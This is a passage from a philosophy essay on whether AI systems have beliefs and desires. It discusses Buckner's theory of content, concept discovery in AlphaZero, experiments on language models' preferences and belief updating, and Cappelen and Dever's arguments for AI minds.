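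Buckner instead defines a state's content by how the state is likely to change in the future. If it changes at all, error-correcting learning in the animal's actual environment will probably make it a better sign of some property, and that property is its content.

Here is a simple version of one of his examples, with invented numbers. A bird has a state that we suspect is about ducks. Looking like a duck, floating and quacking each add 1 point, and the state becomes active at 2 points. A plastic decoy looks like a duck and floats, so it activates the state. The bird then expects to hear quacking but doesn't, so its brain reduces the points for looks and floating to 0.7 each and increases the points for quacking to 1.5. Quacking ducks now score 2.9, while decoys score 1.4, which is too low to activate the state.

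A silent duck also scores 1.4, so the state will miss it. When the duck then flies away, the bird's expectation fails again, which gives it another reason to adjust. Any one adjustment may be wrong, but bad adjustments tend to cause further errors and good ones tend to last. If this process would eventually make the state a better sign of ducks, the state was already about ducks when the decoy set it off, and the bird was mistaken.

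Buckner thinks the same is true of his daughter, who at three saw a tiger at the zoo and exclaimed, "Look at the big kitty!" She couldn't yet tell cats from tigers, but he thinks her concept was already about cats because it was predictable that she would learn to tell them apart.

On this theory, our verdict on a change clearly depends on content. Becoming less sensitive to decoys is an improvement if the bird's state is about ducks, but it makes the state worse if the state is about duck-shaped things, since decoys are duck-shaped. We can also say that the bird was mistaken without mentioning what anybody wanted from it.

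It also suggests a less demanding account of surprise than Davidson's, one that doesn't require an animal to have beliefs about its own beliefs. When a mammal's expectations fail, Buckner says, its brain releases acetylcholine, a chemical that briefly makes parts of the brain easier to change. A large error can therefore cause a large revision.

The process can produce something that looks like insight. Buckner describes a model by Gluck and Myers of how the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, learns to predict what the senses will deliver next. The model is a network with too few units in the middle to store every regularity separately. It therefore merges patterns that predict the same things, and whatever it has learned about one then applies to the others.

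Buckner uses this to explain a 2016 experiment he did with Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber. Ravens hide food, and take more care when another raven is watching. Sceptics had suggested that ravens respond only to where the other bird is looking. The researchers taught ravens to spy through a peephole on a person hiding food, so that the ravens could steal it. Later, the ravens hid their own food with a peephole open and no other raven in sight, while a loudspeaker played raven sounds. They behaved as they did when another raven could see them through an open window, and not as they did when a cover hid them from a raven they could hear.

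The ravens had never hidden food near a peephole before, and there was no gaze for them to respond to. We can explain a raven's caution if it merges its patterns for "visible through a window" and "visible through a peephole" because food is easy to steal in both situations. Some researchers remain unconvinced. The dispute was mainly about whether ravens represent seeing or only the direction of a gaze, and either would be a content. But the experiment counts against describing ravens by a list of habits, since they had no chance to acquire the relevant one.

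The theory seems circular, because an error is a case of misrepresentation, and what a state represents depends on which errors the animal would correct. Buckner replies that the bird compares the sights and sounds it predicted with those it receives, so it doesn't have to compare its state with ducks or know what it will learn later.

This answers the objection only if the bird already has simpler states that represent sights and sounds. Buckner says it does, and that evolution and basic kinds of learning gave these states their contents. So he explains how a system can get from simple contents to more sophisticated ones, but not how it gets contents in the first place. If a machine's inputs represent quacking only because an engineer labelled them that way, the contents the machine builds from them seem partly assigned too.

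The theory excludes the old-fashioned thermostat, which would leave the boiler off for as long as the lamp was on and never change how it worked. Under the theory, some animals also lack ambitious contents. A frog that snaps at pellets as readily as at flies, and never learns to stop, doesn't have a state with the content "fly", though Buckner allows it simpler contents. SmartCredit learned from its errors, but only because the bank supplied the assessors' scores. Buckner sets aside systems that learn like this, because the person who supplies the right answers is doing what the theory has to explain.

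A newer kind of thermostat is a less clear case. Suppose it predicts how fast a room will warm up and corrects itself when it is wrong. If it predicts a rise of 2 degrees in an hour and measures a rise of 1, it halves its figure. Does the figure represent how fast the room warms? Alfred would say that the thermostat merely subtracts one number from another, and that calling one of them a prediction already gives it content. Buckner could answer that the thermostat uses that number as a prediction, because it adjusts the number to match the measurement and not the reverse. It may be best to accept that such a device has very simple content, which would still not mean that bridges have any.

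A bigger problem is that Buckner's theory makes persistent irrationality hard to describe. Suppose Nora's neighbour confuses the two probabilities all his life, and no number of dry mornings would correct him. He would still have beliefs about rain, and we would criticize him for the way he forms them. But on Buckner's theory a state is about whatever its corrections would lead to, so a state whose corrections never lead to rain isn't about rain. Buckner can say that people also get contents in other ways, such as through language and from one another, but the Economic AI may not have these other sources.

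Buckner's theory therefore treats the AI's strange probabilities differently. Suppose the AI uses its output to predict how the stock indices will move, checks the prediction and adjusts its numbers when the prediction is wrong. Then the rise from 60% to 85% may have been a correction, making the first number a better sign of how much real traders were about to invest and a worse sign of what the simulated players would do. On Buckner's theory, the number would be about the traders, and the probability distributions that Cappelen and Dever suggested would be the wrong contents. If instead the AI predicts nothing, and the engineers keep whichever settings raise growth, the theory gives no reason to think its numbers are about anything.

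## Game-playing programs and language models as test cases

The Economic AI is imaginary, so nobody can experiment on it to find out whether its numbers are predictions or just settings that raise growth. Researchers can look inside existing programs, change something and see what happens. Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is a good first example. It chooses moves better than any human, but it can't talk about them, and nobody taught it human ideas about chess.

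AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Given a position, its neural network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. Before moving, AlphaZero searches through possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own answers to those, then plays the move that looks best.

McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could read many human chess concepts from the network's activity, although it was trained without human games. This leaves open whether the network also has concepts that people lack.

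### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to four current or former world chess champions.

Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each unit in a layer of the network. A position's score is the sum of each unit's activity multiplied by its weight. Suppose a layer had three units, with weights of 2, 0 and −1. If their activities were 3, 5 and 1 for a position in the line of play AlphaZero chose, and 2, 6 and 3 for a position in a line it rejected, the scores would be 5 and 1. They searched for weights that gave the chosen line the higher score at every step, or the lower score if the plan was to avoid something. They preferred lists in which most of the weights were zero.

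To find out which candidate concepts a learner could pick up, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished program in positions that called for the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games could. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

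Each grandmaster first tried puzzles that illustrated three or four of the surviving concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's play | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
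| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved White's bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move exposed Black's king, so White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

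Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. With four players and about a dozen puzzles each, some of the improvement could be luck. The players may also have learned only to look for strange moves. The test on the early version of AlphaZero used random positions as a comparison, but no other grandmasters practised on random puzzles, so we can't tell how much of the players' improvement came from the particular concepts.

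### Does AlphaZero represent these concepts?

Even if the grandmasters learned the concepts, this doesn't show that the lists of weights pick out states with content. The players learned from AlphaZero's moves and never saw the weights, which only determined which puzzles they got. Suppose a teacher sorts puzzles by how many minutes AlphaZero spent on each, and her pupils improve after practising the slowest ones. The number of minutes helps her choose good lessons, but it doesn't represent a chess idea.

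We would have better evidence that the states have content if AlphaZero used them to choose its moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, Schut and colleagues found that strengthening the activity associated with a concept could improve AlphaZero's play on puzzles that required that concept. But they did this with concepts people had already labelled, not the new ones they taught to the grandmasters. So for the new concepts, the experiment is better evidence that they usefully describe AlphaZero's play than that its states have content.

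If the new concepts are contents, they are only mildly alien. Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what two of the puzzles for the same concept have in common. The concept is like the factor Cappelen and Dever imagined as the cause of a community's falling lifespans, because that factor also sorted familiar things in a way we had no word for. We can still check whether AlphaZero's plan works in each position, and a grandmaster can explain much of it in ordinary chess terms.

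AlphaZero's estimate of how a game will end is a more promising case than the new concepts. It can favour White in a position that is lost for White, even when nothing in the program is broken. During training, the result of each game corrects the estimate. SmartCredit needed human assessors to supply the right answers, but the rules of chess determine who has won, so AlphaZero comes closer to meeting Buckner's requirement that a system detect its own errors. However, the network no longer changes once training is over. A game played inside a computer is still a real game of chess, so there is no doubt about whether AlphaZero's states concern real chess or a simulation of it.

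We can also assess how AlphaZero reached a move. Moving the bishop to provoke the pawn was well judged if the search had found that the pawn move made the queen sacrifice work, but we would call it lucky if the search had missed the sacrifice. To tell the difference, we have to know which moves the branches of the search stand for.

Alfred would answer that we know this because the engineers wrote the program so that each branch stands for certain moves. He has a point, because this means the engineers assigned the branches their content. Nobody assigned content to the states the network developed in training, but it is much harder to say what those states represent. And once we describe the branches as sequences of moves, we can judge the search without settling what, if anything, the learned states are about.

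### Whether language models have coherent preferences

We can ask language models what they prefer, which we can't do with AlphaZero. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as getting a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each model had to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, and in both orders because a model might favour whichever option came first.

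They then looked for utilities that would account for the answers. Because the answers varied, they gave each outcome an average utility and a variance. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where μ is the average utility, σ² is the variance, and Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and their variances add up to 1, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

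These utilities predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models also rarely had cyclic preferences, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had cycles in fewer than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

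Some of the preferences were ones nobody would have wanted to train into a model. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny valuing one country's people more than another's if asked outright. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

But a model's answers can fit a utility function without revealing stable values. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the same list and made them gradually better or worse. Suppose a model prefers a charity cleaning up a polluted river to a town getting a new library. If it then prefers the library to a charity cleaning up the river and bringing back the fish, it's hard to see what it valued about cleaning up the river.

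The researchers made seven versions of each of 100 outcomes and compared every version with 30 other outcomes, which gave 3,000 curves for each model. A curve passed if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed on 41.3% of its curves when it answered immediately and 58.6% when it reasoned first. GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller model, passed on 54.1% and 74.3%, respectively.

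This test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in a curve fails it. Seven different rates of choosing the outcome, arranged in random order, would pass only once in 5,040 times, so even 41.3% suggests some sensitivity to what makes an outcome better. However, a model that always chose the same side would pass without being sensitive to anything. The results count against treating a model's answers as the product of one settled scale of values, but they don't show that the answers are arbitrary.

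### Whether the preferences affect what models do

Nora's dislike of getting wet leads her to take an umbrella, cancel a picnic or pay for a taxi. If a language model's preferences affected only its answers when somebody asked it to choose between two options, it would be odd to call them desires. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) therefore tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred.

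The researchers first repeated the choice experiment with seven models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations, supposedly for a competition. The researchers told the model that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the instructions and low in the other. Other models then judged which piece of work was better without being told what had been promised.

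| What the researchers compared | How often judges preferred the work with the first condition |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked highly, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An instruction stressing the need for good work, against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class", against calling it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

Promising outcomes the models preferred made no reliable difference to their work. Telling a model to work hard had a large effect, so the models had room to improve and the judges could see improvement. Promising harmful outcomes made the work worse, so the models weren't ignoring the promised consequences. But Zhou and Ackerman chose these harmful outcomes because the developers had probably trained the models to avoid them, and the effect may come from that training more than from a general tendency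 to pursue what the models value.

Failing to work harder for a preferred outcome doesn't show that a model has no preferences. A professional translator might care which charity her client supports and still translate equally well either way, because she thinks that is her job. The model may also not believe that the promised outcome will happen. But if we want desires that explain and justify actions, the utilities from the choice experiment aren't good candidates until they help us make sense of something besides more choices of the same kind.

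A better place to look for desires is the pursuit of a goal set by a user. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview could succeed about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Suppose an agent built on such a model has to repair a program. It runs a test, traces the failure to the wrong file, edits that file and runs the test again. When the test still fails, it looks elsewhere.

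We can say that the agent was wrong about the file and that running the test again was sensible. The user chose the goal, but the agent finds another way to reach it when the first one fails, as a sheepdog does when a tree blocks its path. The agent is more like Malcolm's dog than like a bridge that is too short for the heat, and it is a much better case than the Economic AI for applying the standards we use for action.

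### Whether language models update their beliefs

A language model can respond to evidence without any change to the weights of its network's connections. If someone writes in a conversation that the sky is dark, those words become part of the model's input and can affect its output about rain. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time, from dispositional ones, such as the belief Nora has while asleep that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that in a neural network, activity would carry the occurrent attitudes and the weights would carry the dispositional ones. On this view, a model's occurrent attitudes could change during a conversation while its dispositional ones stayed the same, and the change would be lost when the next conversation began. Most people would retain such a change, but someone with severe amnesia can also draw a sensible conclusion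 and then forget it.

We can test these changes against Bayes' rule, most easily by using odds. Before Nora looked at the sky, her odds of rain were 3 to 7. She thought a dark sky was 4.5 times as likely if rain was coming as if it wasn't, so seeing one should have multiplied her odds by 4.5, raising them to 27 to 14, a probability of about 66%. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to measure how well a model's changes follow the rule, and found that larger and more capable models followed it more consistently.

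The coefficient in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measures the correlation between the change in log odds that Bayes' rule requires and the change that occurs. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee that a model gets the right answer. If every change were half as large as it should be, the correlation would still be perfect, but Nora would end up at about 48% after seeing the dark sky instead of the 66% her own assumptions supported.

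Other tests look for systematic drift. Over a hundred mornings that match Nora's credences, she sees a dark sky on 41 and moves to 66%, and sees a bright sky on the other 59 and moves to about 5%. The average is 30%, her starting credence. So although she expects to change her mind, she can't reasonably expect her credence to rise or fall on average. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

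We can check whether a language model has this property by asking it to predict the next result in a series of coin tosses, adding its prediction to the text as if it were a real result, and repeating the process. The invented results contain no new information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change the model's predictions. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that modern models violated the property in experiments with simple artificial data. This suggests that merely adding to a conversation can shift the probabilities a model gives.

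People don't follow Bayes' rule exactly either. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated an experiment by Cao and colleagues that compared the probability people gave after seeing some evidence with the probability their earlier answers implied. Both people and models differed from Bayes' rule by statistically significant amounts, but their answers were accurate overall. In another part of the study, subjects judged a person who had reasoned in the Bayesian way, and Claude always gave that person the lowest possible ratings for being fair and just.

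The models' answers made part of this comparison too easy. GPT-4o usually assigned the evidence a probability of zero if the hypothesis were false. Bayes' rule then requires certainty in the hypothesis, however unlikely it seemed before, so a model can agree with the rule by giving extreme answers throughout.

It is also unclear whose beliefs the tests measure. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for probabilities that would expose someone to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. If a model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election and a 50% chance of not winning, it should be willing to pay 60 pence for a bet that pays £1 if she wins and 50 pence for one that pays £1 if she doesn't. Together the bets would cost £1.10 and return £1.

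But if the two answers came from separate conversations, we have to decide what the believer is before we can say whether its beliefs are coherent. The beliefs are incoherent if the model itself holds both, but if each conversation has its own beliefs, this is only a disagreement, like one between two people. *From Prompts to Posteriors* therefore collects the probabilities both in separate conversations and within a single one.

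Incoherence can also affect a model's judgments about someone else. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to judge what a person would prefer, for example by estimating how much she would pay for something. No single utility function could reproduce the answers for flights, for apartments or for hotels. These inconsistencies are in judgments about a person's desires, so they don't show that the models have confused desires of their own.

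### Does bad updating count against having beliefs?

In *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think* (2024), Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that ChatGPT has no thoughts because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. They hold that thinkers are by nature rational, and that if ChatGPT thinks, this failure means it isn't rational.

Stoljar and Zhang can argue that ChatGPT doesn't think without undermining their own argument, because they suppose that it thinks only for the sake of argument. A detective can likewise suppose that the butler committed the murder, work out that he would have had to be in two places at once, and conclude that he didn't do it. Stoljar and Zhang need the supposition because a system without beliefs doesn't seem able to respond wrongly to evidence. We can call Nora's neighbour irrational, for example, because he believes that rain is 90% likely.

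It is harder to say how rational a thinker has to be. If thinkers had to respond correctly to all their evidence, nobody would be a thinker. If they only have to do so for the most part, we need to know how widespread ChatGPT's failures are. Tests on more recent models have found partial success, with more capable models doing better. Stoljar and Zhang must also show that ChatGPT is irrational on every plausible interpretation. For example, a false statement about the capital of France is a poor response to the evidence if it expresses a belief, but not if the user has asked for a story set in an imaginary Europe.

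Cappelen and Dever think it is a mistake to treat poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind. They call this mistake the Performance–Existence Fallacy. Children make things up, refuse to defend what they say and cry over imaginary friends. Adults remember events that never happened and see patterns in random data. But we don't doubt that either group has thoughts. Cappelen and Dever also imagine aliens with perfect memories who conclude that humans have no minds because we can't recall everything that happened 742 days ago.

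They are right that a mistake can be a sign of a mind. Nora's neighbour confuses two probabilities, but he looks at the sky to check the weather and takes an umbrella when he expects rain. We can identify his belief because so much of what he does with it makes sense. If his supposed confidence in rain rose whenever a kettle boiled, fell on Tuesdays and had no effect on what he carried, we would lose our reason for thinking that the state was about rain, so we wouldn't conclude that he was extremely irrational about the weather.

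Describing a particular failure of updating presupposes that the system's states have content, but if such failures are common enough, they count against attributing content to it. Most of the evidence about language models seems to concern isolated failures. A model whose predictions about a coin drift is still making predictions about a coin, and a model that revises its probabilities too little is still revising them in response to what it has read. The preference experiments raise more doubt about the attribution, because the supposed desires had little effect outside the questions that revealed them.

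We can't treat the Economic AI's odd percentages as mistakes like the ones people make, because we have no separate reason to think they are opinions rather than settings.

### Finding beliefs and desires inside a model

Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether ChatGPT has internal representations under several theories of representation, including those based on causation, information, function, or a structure shared by a representation and what it represents. They argue that language models satisfy the main conditions of each theory, and conclude that the models have robust internal representations.

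Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that language models have the stable dispositions to act on beliefs and desires that having them requires. They found some evidence of these dispositions when models played games, but not enough to settle the matter. The experiments on preferences support their caution. Newer agents can keep pursuing a task for many hours, which makes such dispositions more plausible, at least for goals that a user has set.

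If a model has representations, we still need to know what role they play. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents an instruction not to kill humans. He therefore wants researchers to identify whole propositions and the system's attitude to each. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of the relevant beliefs, desires, probabilities and other attitudes in an AI system.

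Mazeika and colleagues trained simple linear probes to predict, from a model's internal activity, how much utility the model would assign to an outcome. The probes became more accurate as the models got larger. The activity the probes used might be part of a desire for the outcome, or it might represent how much the writers of the training texts tended to like it. A model could represent those writers' preferences without sharing them, just as a novelist can have a detailed idea of what her greedy character wants without wanting it herself.

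To decide between these, researchers could increase the activity and see whether the model only changes its answers or also works harder for the outcome, chooses different means and looks for ways to bring it about. If only the answers changed, we would have little reason to call the activity a desire. Identifying an attitude from a system's internal state still depends on what that state does in the system, so we still have to decide how to assess the system's actions.

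Chalmers tries to avoid some of the dispute by allowing for generalized propositional attitudes, which needn't be mental states. He thinks even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and aims at a particular one. This would make it much easier to say that language models represent things. But a thermostat's content may only be assigned to it, so having a generalized attitude doesn't show that a system's states have content in their own right. The more interesting claim is that a model's states work together as beliefs and desires do, and supporting it requires evidence about how the model updates its states and acts.

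### Do we still need the argument from the point of content?

In the paper on alien content, Cappelen and Dever doubted that AI systems had beliefs or desires, so they needed another way to extend content to these systems. In *Going Whole Hog*, they argue more directly, starting from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France. They then use general connections between mental states to infer others. If ChatGPT answers the question, for example, it presumably knows something, and if it knows something, it believes it. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent.

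This argument doesn't use the purpose of attributing content to show that ChatGPT has content. If we can simply observe that ChatGPT answers questions, we already know that its outputs mean something, and we can assess them without first asking what assessment is for. Cappelen and Dever also say that their argument doesn't presuppose functionalism.

Alfred would deny that we observe ChatGPT answering questions. He thinks we only observe it printing "Paris", and take this for an answer because a person who printed it would be answering. Cappelen and Dever reply to such sceptics by asking what their alternative explains. A sceptic might say that ChatGPT is just a sophisticated autocomplete program and that this explains everything it does. If "everything" includes understanding questions, she has accepted that ChatGPT understands them, and if it doesn't, she has simply assumed that ChatGPT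 lacks understanding.

This reply is too quick, because Alfred can leave open whether ChatGPT understands the question and ask whether we need to suppose that it does to explain why it prints "Paris", corrects itself when someone challenges it and uses the same information to plan a trip to France. Asking this doesn't beg the question on either side. But he would have to provide the explanation, and "it predicts the next word" isn't enough, because it doesn't explain why the next word is "Paris" and not "Lyon". For SmartCredit, "it copies the old assessors" explained every label well. We have no explanation nearly as short and informative for a model that can discuss almost any subject.

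The best case for content in language models rests on their many connected abilities, on research into their internal representations and, increasingly, on what they do as agents, rather than on the argument from the point of content. If that case succeeds, we can rationally assess a language model because it has beliefs and perhaps desires, and we don't have to loosen our standards to do so. If the tests show that a model's states aren't coherent enough, the purpose of assessment doesn't make them coherent.

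The purpose of attributing content might still help us choose between interpretations. When a language model gives a probability of 60%, we may have to decide whether the number expresses its own confidence or its estimate of what most people would say. We could favor the interpretation that makes better sense of how the number changes with new evidence and how the model uses it to choose what to do. This is how Cappelen and Dever's argument works on the selection reading.

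AlphaZero doesn't hold conversations in which we could observe it answering questions, so Cappelen and Dever can't use the argument they make for ChatGPT. They also couldn't use it for a system that expressed only contents we couldn't understand, since we couldn't tell whether it was answering us. They still take such alien content seriously in their later book, which has a speculative chapter on it. For both kinds of system, they need either the argument from the point of content or some other reason to think there is anything to interpret.
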